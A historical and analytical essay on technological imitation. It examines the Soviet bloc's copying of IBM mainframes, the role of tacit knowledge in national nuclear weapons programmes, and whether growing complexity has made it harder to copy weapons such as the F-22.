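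The engineers had to write new microprograms because IBM's depended on the timing of IBM's circuits. Each System/360 logic module combined separate tiny components, while Ryad used integrated circuits, which put all the components on one piece of silicon and ran at different speeds from IBM's modules. The CIA found some evidence that the designers had tried to use IBM's microprograms in the ES-1020, which may have caused its early failures. Customers who received the first ES-1020s needed a software developer to rewrite the programs that controlled the flow of data to and from disks and other devices.

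The chips were also copies, modeled on the Texas Instruments 7400 series, a standard set of simple logic circuits. Soviet factories tried to make each chip fit the same socket and do the same job as the American one. The first published circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later diagrams show an extra transistor in each circuit. American makers added gold to a specific part of the chip to keep one transistor from switching off too slowly. Soviet factories could not yet do this precisely enough, and the extra transistor compensated, making their chip about as fast as the basic American one. The CIA put the Soviet manufacturing methods five to seven years behind.

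The ES-1050, at the top of the range, had serious faults, and some machines barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation. Its designers chose a very fast type of circuit that ran extremely hot, probably because they could not make the ordinary type fast enough. They mounted the chips on boards with twelve layers of wiring, where American designers rarely used more than four. The CIA suspected that they had believed Western articles praising multilayer boards and had not noticed that American firms lost enthusiasm when too many boards came out faulty. Published papers had been just as poor a guide for the laser builders Collins studied.

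The Polish ES-1032 shows how much the parts mattered. Engineers in Wrocław designed it outside the joint programme, using original Texas Instruments chips. It had the same architecture as the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033, which came out at about the same time, but its processor, memory and data channels fitted into one cabinet instead of three. It was more than twice as fast as the ES-1022 while drawing slightly less power, and nearly as fast as the ES-1033 on little more than half the power. Better boards and semiconductor memory partly explain the difference. Przhijalkovskiy attributes the Soviet machines' weaker performance to the Soviet equivalents of these chips, which he says performed half as well and lacked the more complex types. Soviet rules banned foreign parts that had no Soviet equivalent, and the Soviet Union did not import the ES-1032.

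Some shortages were more basic. The chemical industry could not reliably supply the plastic that seals a chip's case, so chips failed often, especially in cabinets cooled by fans. Disk drives needed precision bearings, flat metal plates and magnetic varnish, all of which were always in short supply. The military bought no more than a fifth of the output, but it wanted every machine to survive shocks of 15 times the force of gravity, which made the whole series heavier and more expensive.

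The software was closer to a direct copy. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on the East German ES-1040, the best made of the first models, though a Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 failed. The Soviet versions kept IBM's English commands, and some computer operators had to work with a dictionary beside them. Yet Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to copy IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, which is slower than the average imitator in Mansfield's study. The programmers had to fix many small mismatches between the software and the new hardware. They also learned little from manuals about testing a very large program, and many young programmers found the work tedious.

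### Ten years of machines

The table pairs each main model with the IBM machine it most resembled. For the first series, the completion dates come from Przhijalkovskiy and the pairings from the CIA. The later dates and pairings come from a 1991 study by Rameev, which Malinovsky reproduces. Speeds are in thousands of operations per second.

| Series | Model | Speed | Year | IBM counterpart | Lag in years |
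|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryad-1 | ES-1020 | 20 | 1971 | 360/30 (1965) | 6 |
| Ryad-1 | ES-1030 | 70 | 1972 | 360/40 (1965) | 7 |
| Ryad-1 | ES-1040 | 250 | 1973 | 360/50 (1965) | 8 |
| Ryad-1 | ES-1050 | 450 | 1973 | 360/65 (1965) | 8 |
| Interim | ES-1022 | 80 | 1974 | 360/50 (1965) | 9 |
| Interim | ES-1033 | 200 | 1975 | 370/145 (1971) | 4 |
| Ryad-2 | ES-1035 | 160 | 1977 | 370/138 (1976) | 1 |
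| Ryad-2 | ES-1060 | 1,050 | 1977 | 370/158 (1973) | 4 |
| Ryad-2 | ES-1055 | 425 | 1978 | 370/155 (1971) | 7 |
| Ryad-2 | ES-1045 | 660 | 1979 | 3031 (1978) | 1 |
| Ryad-3 | ES-1036 | 400 | 1983 | 370/148 (1977) | 6 |
| Ryad-3 | ES-1046 | 1,300 | 1984 | 3031 (1978) | 6 |
| Ryad-3 | ES-1066 | 5,500 | 1984 | 3033 (1980) | 4 |

Some of Rameev's pairings understate the Soviet lag. They show it falling from about seven years to one and then growing again, but he matched machines by nominal speed alone. He pairs the ES-1045 with an IBM machine from 1978, although he pairs the faster ES-1060 with one from 1973. Against that 1973 machine, the ES-1045 would be six years late. The ES-1036 was roughly as fast as the ES-1055, whose IBM counterpart dates from 1971, so on speed alone the ES-1036 could be twelve years late. Rameev also dates the IBM 3033 to 1980, but IBM announced it in 1977.

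The lag is clearer from the dates when new features arrived. It was never much under seven years, and it was growing by the end. IBM was using chips instead of magnetic cores for main memory in 1971, and Soviet machines made the change between about 1978 and 1981. Virtual memory, which lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory, came to IBM's System/370 in 1972. The CIA doubted that any Ryad machine would have it in full before mid-1980. By 1976 American and Japanese makers of IBM-compatible machines were using gate arrays, chips that each held about a hundred logic circuits. The first Ryad computer with such chips appeared in 1988, and the Penza factory refused to put it into production.

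The machines were also slower and fewer than planned. In 1967 the planners wanted four designs with speeds of up to 20,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 2 million operations per second. The first three reached 20,000, 70,000 and 450,000. The fourth became the ES-1060, which was delayed until the second series and reached about half its target speed. Przhijalkovskiy counts 1,025 Soviet and Bulgarian machines by the end of 1975. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, cites an estimate, which it attributes to CIA sources, that the bloc had by then built only 10 to 15 per cent of the ES computers it expected. If that is right, the plan was for roughly 7,000 to 10,000.

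Factories caught up later, building more than 5,000 machines in each of the next three five-year periods and nearly 17,000 in total by the end of the programme. The whole Minsk range, the most common Soviet computers before Ryad, totalled 3,906. But the factories made only 87 ES-1050s, compared with 454 of Lebedev's BESM-6 machines.

Few people defended the machines' reliability. CIA analysts reported fires at sites with the ES-1020 and ES-1022, possibly because of the material in the circuit boards. Levin, who defends the programme, admits that reliability "left much to be desired" and that the organisations designing, making and using the computers coordinated poorly.

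### The moving target

Every new Ryad series began with a finished IBM product. IBM delivered its first System/370 machines in 1971, just as the first Ryad model passed its tests. The bloc's chief designers first discussed a matching series in July 1972 and approved the programme in April 1974, and engineers finished most of the models in 1977 and 1978. The bloc therefore spent about a year and a half studying what IBM had done, nearly two years agreeing on a programme, and three or four years on design. Even if the committees had agreed at once and the engineers had worked as fast as IBM's, the bloc would still have been behind IBM by however long it took to study the new machine, while IBM worked on the next one.

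Faster engineers can shorten the lag, but the follower still has to wait for the leader's next product before starting its own. A copier that follows the leader's interface also cannot easily add features before the leader does. The CIA noted that engineers could have added virtual memory to the first Ryad machines in their own way. But the machines would then have been unable to run IBM's operating system, and running it was the reason for copying IBM, so the engineers waited to add virtual memory the way IBM had.

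A technology leader can also stop publishing technical details. By 1980 IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into secret microprograms, and the CIA expected Soviet intelligence to target IBM directly. Soviet officials had tried and failed to get a blanket licence for IBM's newer software. IBM was interested in selling to the bloc, according to Przhijalkovskiy, but could not get the US government's approval, and the talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

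Compatibility could also slow IBM, because its customers had paid for the same programs and it could not change its architecture freely. A copier who had mastered one generation could therefore reuse much of the work. The CIA still expected the lag to widen, and predicted in 1980 that the computers the bloc used in the late 1980s would be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Rameev's count of Soviet general-purpose machines on 1 January 1989 roughly fits this prediction. About half of the 13,613 machines matched IBM technology of 1971 or earlier, though the best new models were more advanced.

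### Did the decision ruin Soviet computing?

Malinovsky argues that Soviet designers had won a strong position in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the country gave it up in steps, first by copying IBM, then by copying American microprocessors, and finally by abandoning its own designs and importing computers. Rameev calculated that breakdowns and repairs cost the Soviet Union about 500 million roubles in 1989 alone. Critics also regret that two skilled people, Rameev and Sulim, left and that Lebedev's advice was ignored.

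Many of the worst failures had little to do with IBM's architecture. In the late 1970s the ministry that made chips resisted producing large integrated circuits for computers, because a computer needed several hundred different types in small numbers and the planning system gave factories no profit on short runs. More than a fifth of all ES machines were ES-1022s, a model still in production in the 1980s although its IBM equivalent dated from 1965. A Soviet-designed architecture would have relied on the same chip factories and planning system.

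Lebedev's old institute offers a partial test, because it kept designing its own supercomputers, the Elbrus series. These were late too, and in the 1980s some of the main customers asked for an ES supercomputer to fill the gap. But a supercomputer is harder to build than an office machine, so the comparison is imperfect.

Better evidence comes from the American firm Amdahl and the Japanese firms Fujitsu and Hitachi, which also chose to make IBM-compatible computers. Przhijalkovskiy says that Amdahl and Fujitsu were using gate arrays in fast machines before IBM did. Following another firm's interface therefore does not force a copier to use slower hardware. Amdahl also had an advantage that the Soviet Union lacked, because its founder, Gene Amdahl, had been one of the chief architects of the System/360.

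The critics have a better case on software. The CIA thought Soviet programmers had translated IBM's operating systems without understanding why IBM had designed them as it had, and had added nothing significant. Tupolev's engineers had learned more from their copy. The bloc later produced operating systems that Przhijalkovskiy calls original, but he concedes that many users, especially government bodies, preferred IBM's.

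Ordinary users gained a great deal. From 1973 ES computers came with operating systems and translators for several programming languages, a bigger package than any Soviet manufacturer had sold before, and users could run much of the software written in the rest of the world. It is less certain how well they used it. The CIA criticised the documentation and support, though Soviet computer users had similar complaints before there were many ES machines. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) cites a June 1973 *Izvestiya* article headlined "At one-third of capacity: why computer efficiency is low", and a *Pravda* article from the same month about who would service the computers.

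The decision to copy IBM looks defensible for ordinary office and factory computing, where the country needed software more than original designs. It looks worse for the fastest machines, as Lebedev had warned. It is impossible to know what Rameev or Glushkov would have built with the same money, though they would still have been limited to the chips then available.

Software for the ES computers stayed in use after the machines were replaced. After the Soviet Union broke up and the factories closed, about 1,500 users replaced their ES computers with cheap second-hand IBM 4381s, and about a hundred bought newer IBM mainframes. New Russian companies, formed from the institute that had led the programme, moved the old programs to the IBM machines.

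## Nuclear weapons: what documents and spies could not supply

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the atomic bomb designed at the American laboratory there. The Soviet Union exploded a near-copy in August 1949. Britain, which had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, tested its own bomb in October 1952. Both programmes took longer than the American original, although the Soviets had the design on paper and the British employed people who had worked on it.

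In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used this history to argue that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people hold in their skills and judgement. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, they argued, the physics would survive in textbooks, but the skill would be lost when the last designers died. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it, even with the old drawings. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article with light editing in *Knowing Machines*.

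### Why physicists expected the design to be easy

When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, the principle of the bomb was understood well enough for the physicist Robert Serber to explain it to new staff in five lectures. Many physicists thought the hard part would be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium, the fissile materials that sustain an explosive chain reaction, and that was a job for huge plants elsewhere. Edward Teller recalled that his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join the laboratory because, once the material existed, putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious".

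Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors, but the practical work also kept expanding. The physicists had expected to buy one major component from the army or navy, but had to design it themselves. In early 1944 they found that plutonium made in reactors behaved differently from the tiny laboratory samples they had studied, and in July they abandoned their planned design for it. Oppenheimer's colleagues had to talk him out of resigning. The replacement raised problems in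 fluid dynamics, which most nuclear physicists knew less well. The physicists' first attempts at these problems were too mathematical, and much of their physical understanding came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist.

The physicists may simply have lacked explicit knowledge from other subjects, such as metallurgy and engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the record suggested that tacit knowledge was missing too, but accepted that it did not settle the matter because the historians of Los Alamos had not been asking this question. Either way, nuclear physics alone was far from enough, and the missing knowledge was too varied for a small group to supply.

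### What the designers said about their work

Between 1989 and 1991 the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By then designers were simulating explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines of code. But one designer said the programs left out "major pieces of physics", and a prediction counted as pretty good if the measured energy came within 25 per cent of it.

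Designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which results to trust and which changes would matter. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

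Much of this judgement was collective. Younger designers took their simulations to senior ones for review, and many colleagues examined every design before it went into production. Factories also relied on designers to judge whether a component with a nick or a scratch still counted as the same part. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such queries a month for each type of weapon.

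Many of these people wanted nuclear testing to continue, and stressing the limits of computers helped their case against a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this objection themselves and answered that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

A weakness that is harder to answer is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on small, light, highly refined weapons with thin margins for error, while a simple, heavy bomb tolerates more mistakes. The interviews are therefore probably better evidence of how a leader keeps its lead than of what a follower needs to build its first weapon.

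### How long the programmes took

MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the national programmes. The table uses the dates they gave in 1995, and the numbers of years are calculated from those dates. "First bomb" means the first test explosion, except for South Africa and Israel, where it means the first complete weapon.

| Country | Start | First bomb | Years | First hydrogen bomb | Further years |
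|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | none then known | |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | none then known | |
| Israel | about 1957, uncertain | about 1968, uncertain | about 11 | unclear | |

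Even the fastest follower took about a third longer than the United States to build its first bomb. Mansfield, by contrast, found that imitators were on average faster than innovators.

The starting dates make some countries look faster than they were, however. The Soviet Union ran a small project during the war, and British scientists did important early research in 1940 and 1941. American work also began before 1942. More importantly, the countries differed greatly in money, industry and urgency. The United States gave its project wartime priority and the resources of the world's largest economy, and no later programme had both.

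### The Soviet copy

Soviet intelligence knew of Western research on an atomic bomb by September 1941, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Fuchs was the most valuable of several sources. In the second half of 1945 his documents reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They had started their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

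Tupolev's engineers had a B-29 to take apart, but Khariton's team had no American bomb and could check their parts only against a description and their own experiments. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", and that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

As head of the project, he had reason to play down the spies, but the staffing supports his account. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the new design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His scientists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, became his deputy to run the engineering side. The finished bomb differed from the American one only in minor ways.

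The documents helped most with choosing a direction. Together with the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of its bomb project, they gave Soviet managers the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. The Americans had pursued two fissile materials and more than one design because they did not know which would work. The Soviet Union, which had just lost much of its industry in the war, could concentrate on one of each.

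### The British copy

Britain appeared to have a much better starting position. British scientists, including refugees from Germany, had led the way in arguing that a bomb was feasible, and several of them played central roles at Los Alamos. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this collaboration. When Britain began its own project in 1947, it too decided to copy the bomb that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki.

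The British had agreed to leave their written records behind, so the veterans wrote a working manual from memory, hoping it would let them skip "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, whose knowledge for a while helped both the British and Soviet bomb projects, was especially useful. Spying had made him remember the details unusually well, and unlike his colleagues he had taken documents out of the laboratory.

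The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they knew less about how to make the components. The twenty-odd veterans had not seen every part of a laboratory of 3,000 people, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, for example, was sketchy. British scientists had to repeat experiments whose detailed results were in the files they had left behind. In November 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 working on the weapon.

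The British also changed the design. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, and the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon. They decided to finish assembly in the air, which created a new hazard. William Penney, who led the project, reluctantly altered the design in September 1950 because of this. He approved another version in 1951. Engineers were still solving serious problems in the last months before the test.

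Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it had twenty Los Alamos veterans and the Soviet Union had none. This suggests that the main obstacle was not a lack of skills that only experienced people could bring. Twenty veterans may have been too few, but the more likely reason is that Stalin gave his project's leaders everything they asked for. In Britain, other government bodies resisted releasing skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on producing fissile material.

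### Material or skill?

The dates don't distinguish the effects of skill from those of material, because every country in the table, with Israel as a partial exception, had to build plants for fissile material while it designed a bomb. The plants were by far the larger job. Building the American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, took 45,000 workers at its peak.

Suppose a country needs four years to build reactors and extract plutonium, and three years to design a weapon. If it does both at once, it can test after four years. The test date would stay the same if perfect documents cut the design work to one year, or if inexperience added a year to it. The longer task determines the total time, so a slow programme may have had excellent designers who were waiting for plutonium.

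MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they could not tell how long the design work alone would have taken. In Britain, the last year was a rush to complete the design and obtain enough plutonium, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other. Soviet accounts describe engineers struggling with the bomb itself, but also the creation of an entire atomic industry.

Livermore's early tests come closer to showing the difficulty of design alone, because the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to the American stock of fissile material and to Los Alamos's drawings and data. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower under the bomb standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory's first success came in March 1955.

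In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis treats Livermore's failures as an excellent example of how little documents help without experience. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying new materials and methods, so its failures are better evidence that novelty is risky than that copying is hard. Overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded with their first tests, though most had no contact with experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this appears to count against their argument. Those countries probably succeeded because they chose cautious designs and spent years preparing them.

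Pakistan may be a better test. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that China had tested in 1966. Dennis, citing press reports, adds that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still needed several years to make the design work. One American official reportedly said that a cookbook does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. If the reports are right, Pakistan had a proven design and, by 1982, some of the material, so it mainly lacked practical skill. But the reports come from officials and journalists, and Pakistan has never published its own account.

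However, three of the four countries that followed the United States moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than it had, and China did so in three years. By that stage each had a working design team and presumably a supply of fissile material. The American designers also thought written knowledge was more useful for this second step. So tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first weapon and less for later ones, while the team that built the first is still there.

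### Buying the equipment

A follower can now buy some of what Los Alamos had to invent. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that any trained person could run. Similarly, computers now do the kind of calculations that wives of Los Alamos scientists once worked out on mechanical calculators.

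Iraq's well-funded nuclear weapons programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. Its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised equipment from firms in at least seven countries. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors examined the programme in unusual detail. They found at least five successive designs, none of them final, and one inspector suggested that the bomb might have gone off if it had fallen off a desk.

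An Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, leaving Iraq with the harder job of enriching uranium. It had not produced enough enriched uranium for a single bomb. Iraq therefore failed on material as well as design, but a shortage of skilled people held back both.

Libya started with much less. It bought equipment and documents through Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, and gave up the programme in 2003 without having built a weapon. Khan apparently promised a complete production system, including the means to shape the fissile material. Dennis asks who in Libya could have used it, and notes that Qaddafi had also bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his forces could operate. Such a country would have depended on its supplier for every repair.

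Libya's failure is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it looks, since Libya seems never to have received the complete system. It mostly illustrates absorptive capacity, because Libya had few engineers who could have used even the explicit knowledge it bought. Dennis writes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He thinks a determined country with money, time and a civilian nuclear industry will be difficult to stop.

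### Where later programmes found their people

After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills, and paid many of them to do peaceful research. There was no mass exodus to hostile states. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) argues that governments were worried about the wrong movement of scientists. Countries that built a bomb, or made real progress towards one, almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of the work. They sent their own scientists abroad early on, often under a civilian energy programme, and brought them home.

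South Africa is her main case. In the 1950s it had physicists who understood the theory but had never run a nuclear programme. In the 1960s it sent students and staff to foreign laboratories, some under Atoms for Peace, an American scheme to share civilian nuclear technology. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. As the programme matured, South Africa trained more of its people at home.

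This complicates MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison. They recorded whether each country had significant contact with a team that had already designed a bomb, and found little such contact except in Britain's case. The scientists Carrigan describes learned their skills in reactor work and civilian research, then took them home. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves name the nuclear power industry as the most important other source of relevant skill. So a programme that looks like independent reinvention may have drawn a good deal of tacit knowledge from neighbouring fields.

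Training abroad does not supply everything. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet a significant number of their centrifuges broke apart. They traced the fault to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost those centrifuges and probably some weeks. Iran may also be an exception to Carrigan's rule about foreigners, since Dennis reports that it apparently hired a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised skill.

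### What a successful test told everyone else

Before 1945 nobody could be sure that a bomb was practical. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research in the United States, set up three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. He went back to President Roosevelt for approval of a full-scale effort only after the third committee said a weapon was possible within a reasonable time. French, German and Soviet physicists were mostly less confident than their colleagues in America and Britain, and their governments would not commit money on the American scale.

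Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb could be built. Within months, the Soviet Union made its modest research project a national priority, both because it feared the West and because it was now more confident of success. The British test of 1952 undermined a French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and France committed itself to building one in 1954. China's test in 1964 suggested to poorer countries that they could build one too. Doubts about early designs had also delayed the American hydrogen bomb, but later countries knew that such a weapon was possible.

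Once a country had used a nuclear weapon, it could not keep secret that such a weapon worked, and followers learned this at no cost. An engineer cannot build a bomb from this knowledge alone, but it lets a government keep funding the work after a failure, because the government knows that the goal is reachable and that the fault lies in its own attempt.

### Can a country forget?

MacKenzie and Spinardi describe an early example of judgement fading in the United States, which stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Some senior designers left, and younger staff increasingly trusted the computer programs. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected weapons in storage, and confidence in many of the existing weapons fell.

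Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of how workers had made it in the 1980s. Almost everyone who knew how had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. The agency spent $69 million on Fogbank production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

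The agency had foreseen the danger and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and look for a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed a substitute only at a late stage. GAO thought the agency might have avoided the delay by carrying out the plan properly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the audit as showing that bad planning and management mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff, and the Arms Control Association also blamed mismanagement.

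Both explanations can be true. Forgetting the process made the job hard, and poor management left too little time to learn it again. The agency had a similar problem with a plastic in the B61 bomb. It no longer made the plastic and failed to develop a replacement, so it salvaged the original from bombs it was taking apart.

Fogbank is nevertheless a mild case of lost knowledge. The agency had a pilot plant and working laboratories, and had stopped making the material only in the previous decade. It relearned how to make it within a few years. That would be much harder after two generations without any weapons laboratories.

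MacKenzie and Spinardi saw limits to "uninvention" themselves. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, and civilian industry would keep some of the skills alive. A future government or terrorist group might also settle for a crude weapon, whereas every well-documented programme had aimed at the first step towards a modern arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a crude bomb would need much less skill, especially if its builders could buy fissile material. So besides the loss of skill, they wanted tight control over such material and political reasons for countries not to want a bomb. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which would slow a country trying to rebuild its arsenal, and hoped the delay would give other governments time to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a 2023 article, finds that later work on making disarmament permanent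 has mostly concerned arms control, law and verification.

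## German battleships and Chinese stealth aircraft: does complexity make copying harder?

In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years. The United States put its F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005, and by 2019 China had been trying to build an equal for some twenty years and had not succeeded. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare these cases and argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy since the late nineteenth century.

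Andrea Gilli, then at the NATO Defense College in Rome, and his brother Mauro, then at ETH Zurich, set out the main general theory of why some countries fail to copy weapons in a 2019 article in *International Security*. It disputes a common view in their field, drawn partly from Gerschenkron's idea of the advantage of backwardness, that rising powers can catch up cheaply. Many scholars also expected globalisation and hacking to make catching up easier. Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) responded in the same journal later that year, in *Correspondence*.

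Gilli and Gilli argue that a copier saves time and money only if it can acquire the necessary factories and skills without much trouble, and if the leader's know-how reaches it before the weapon is out of date. They think growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet.

### What complexity does to a copier

The Gillis estimate that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part may interfere with others through heat, vibration, corrosion or electrical noise. If any two parts could interfere, a machine with *n* parts would have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, or about 125,000 pairs for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never interfere, and designers try to keep systems separate, but the Gillis argue that modern fighters are too tightly integrated for an engineer to study one system at a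 time.

These counts are rough and aren't enough on their own to show that complexity makes copying harder. Soviet engineers built the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29 with about 105,000 parts, in two years.

Precision matters at least as much. A change of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a spinning engine part can affect the whole engine. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Aircraft software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the newer F-35. Engineers copying an aircraft can measure a metal bracket, but they cannot work out a program's logic by looking at the plane.

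Skills from other industries also help less than they used to. In the early twentieth century, factories making quite different goods used the same machine tools, and companies that made bicycles and sewing machines found it easy to make cars. Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Military jet engines now need more precise tools than any commercial firm has. The Soviet Union had the same problem with submarine propellers. A spy ring led by the American John Walker obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

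Knowledge is also spread among more people than before. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. One defector could therefore bring very little of that knowledge. The Gillis add that it spreads slowly because it is held by organisations, which seldom move.

### Germany's answer to HMS Dreadnought

Dreadnought had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, and steam turbines made it faster. The first fire-control systems, which helped gunners aim at long range, soon let ships of its type fight at 12,000 yards or more, up from a few thousand.

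Germany seemed badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and by 1906 it had little more than a decade of serious experience in building its own. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that bigger and more expensive ships would lose him political support, and he obstructed German research on turbines. The navy ignored reports of what the British were planning. German yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, though they had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903.

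Once the German navy changed its approach, it caught up quickly. By 1910–11 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six-inch armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as strong as eight-inch British plate. The navy bought a British rangefinder, then thought to be the best available, and found that its own new device performed about as well. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shots and 2.3 per cent of German shots hit. Hit rates also depend on crews, range and visibility, so the turbines and the armour are better evidence of technical equality.

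Germany started from a stronger position than its record in shipbuilding suggests. Krupp could make excellent steel, and the German chemical industry gave the navy better propellant than the British had. Germany's absorptive capacity was low only in warships, and at the time a country could fill that gap with skills from other industries. This fits the Gillis' theory, but it also means that the German case shows how fast a leading industrial country could copy, and is little evidence about weaker ones.

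### China's attempt to match the F-22

The F-22's shape and surface make it hard for radar to detect. Its engines can keep it above the speed of sound without afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust to add thrust. The engine nozzles can also tilt to turn the aircraft sharply. Its computers combine data from many sensors into one picture for the pilot.

China had several advantages that Germany lacked. Its economy grew more than thirtyfold between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's nearly doubled between 1890 and 1916. Its military spending rose from $23 billion to $228 billion. Western aerospace companies set up in China, and Russia licensed its Su-27 fighter and taught Chinese workers to assemble it. Hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had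 come down in Serbia in 1999.

The result was the J-20, which entered service in 2017. The Gillis judged it inferior to the F-22. Radar and heat sensors could detect its sides and rear more easily. Its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones that help keep an aircraft stable, made its front easier to detect too. Chinese media reported problems with the flight-control software. The brothers had little information about the J-20's radar and sensor software, but they thought it was even harder to write, so they inferred from the flight-control problems that it must be weak too.

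They also tried to measure what China had saved, citing an estimate of $100–120 million for a J-20, compared with $143 million for an F-22. They call this an advantage of 14 to 20 per cent, but the figures give 16 to 30 per cent. These prices don't measure imitation cost as Mansfield did, because the price of one aircraft may leave out research and development. Development time is a more useful comparison. Both fighters took about twenty years to go from project start to service, so China saved almost no time, unlike Mansfield's average imitator.

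The brothers offer one more, less convincing comparison. In 2017 the US Air Force looked into reopening the F-22 production line, six years after production stopped. It would have cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what the air force had paid for the original aircraft. The Gillis see this as a country struggling to copy its own technology. But restarting a closed factory requires replacing tools and finding suppliers, even if no knowledge has been lost.

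### Why the engines were so difficult

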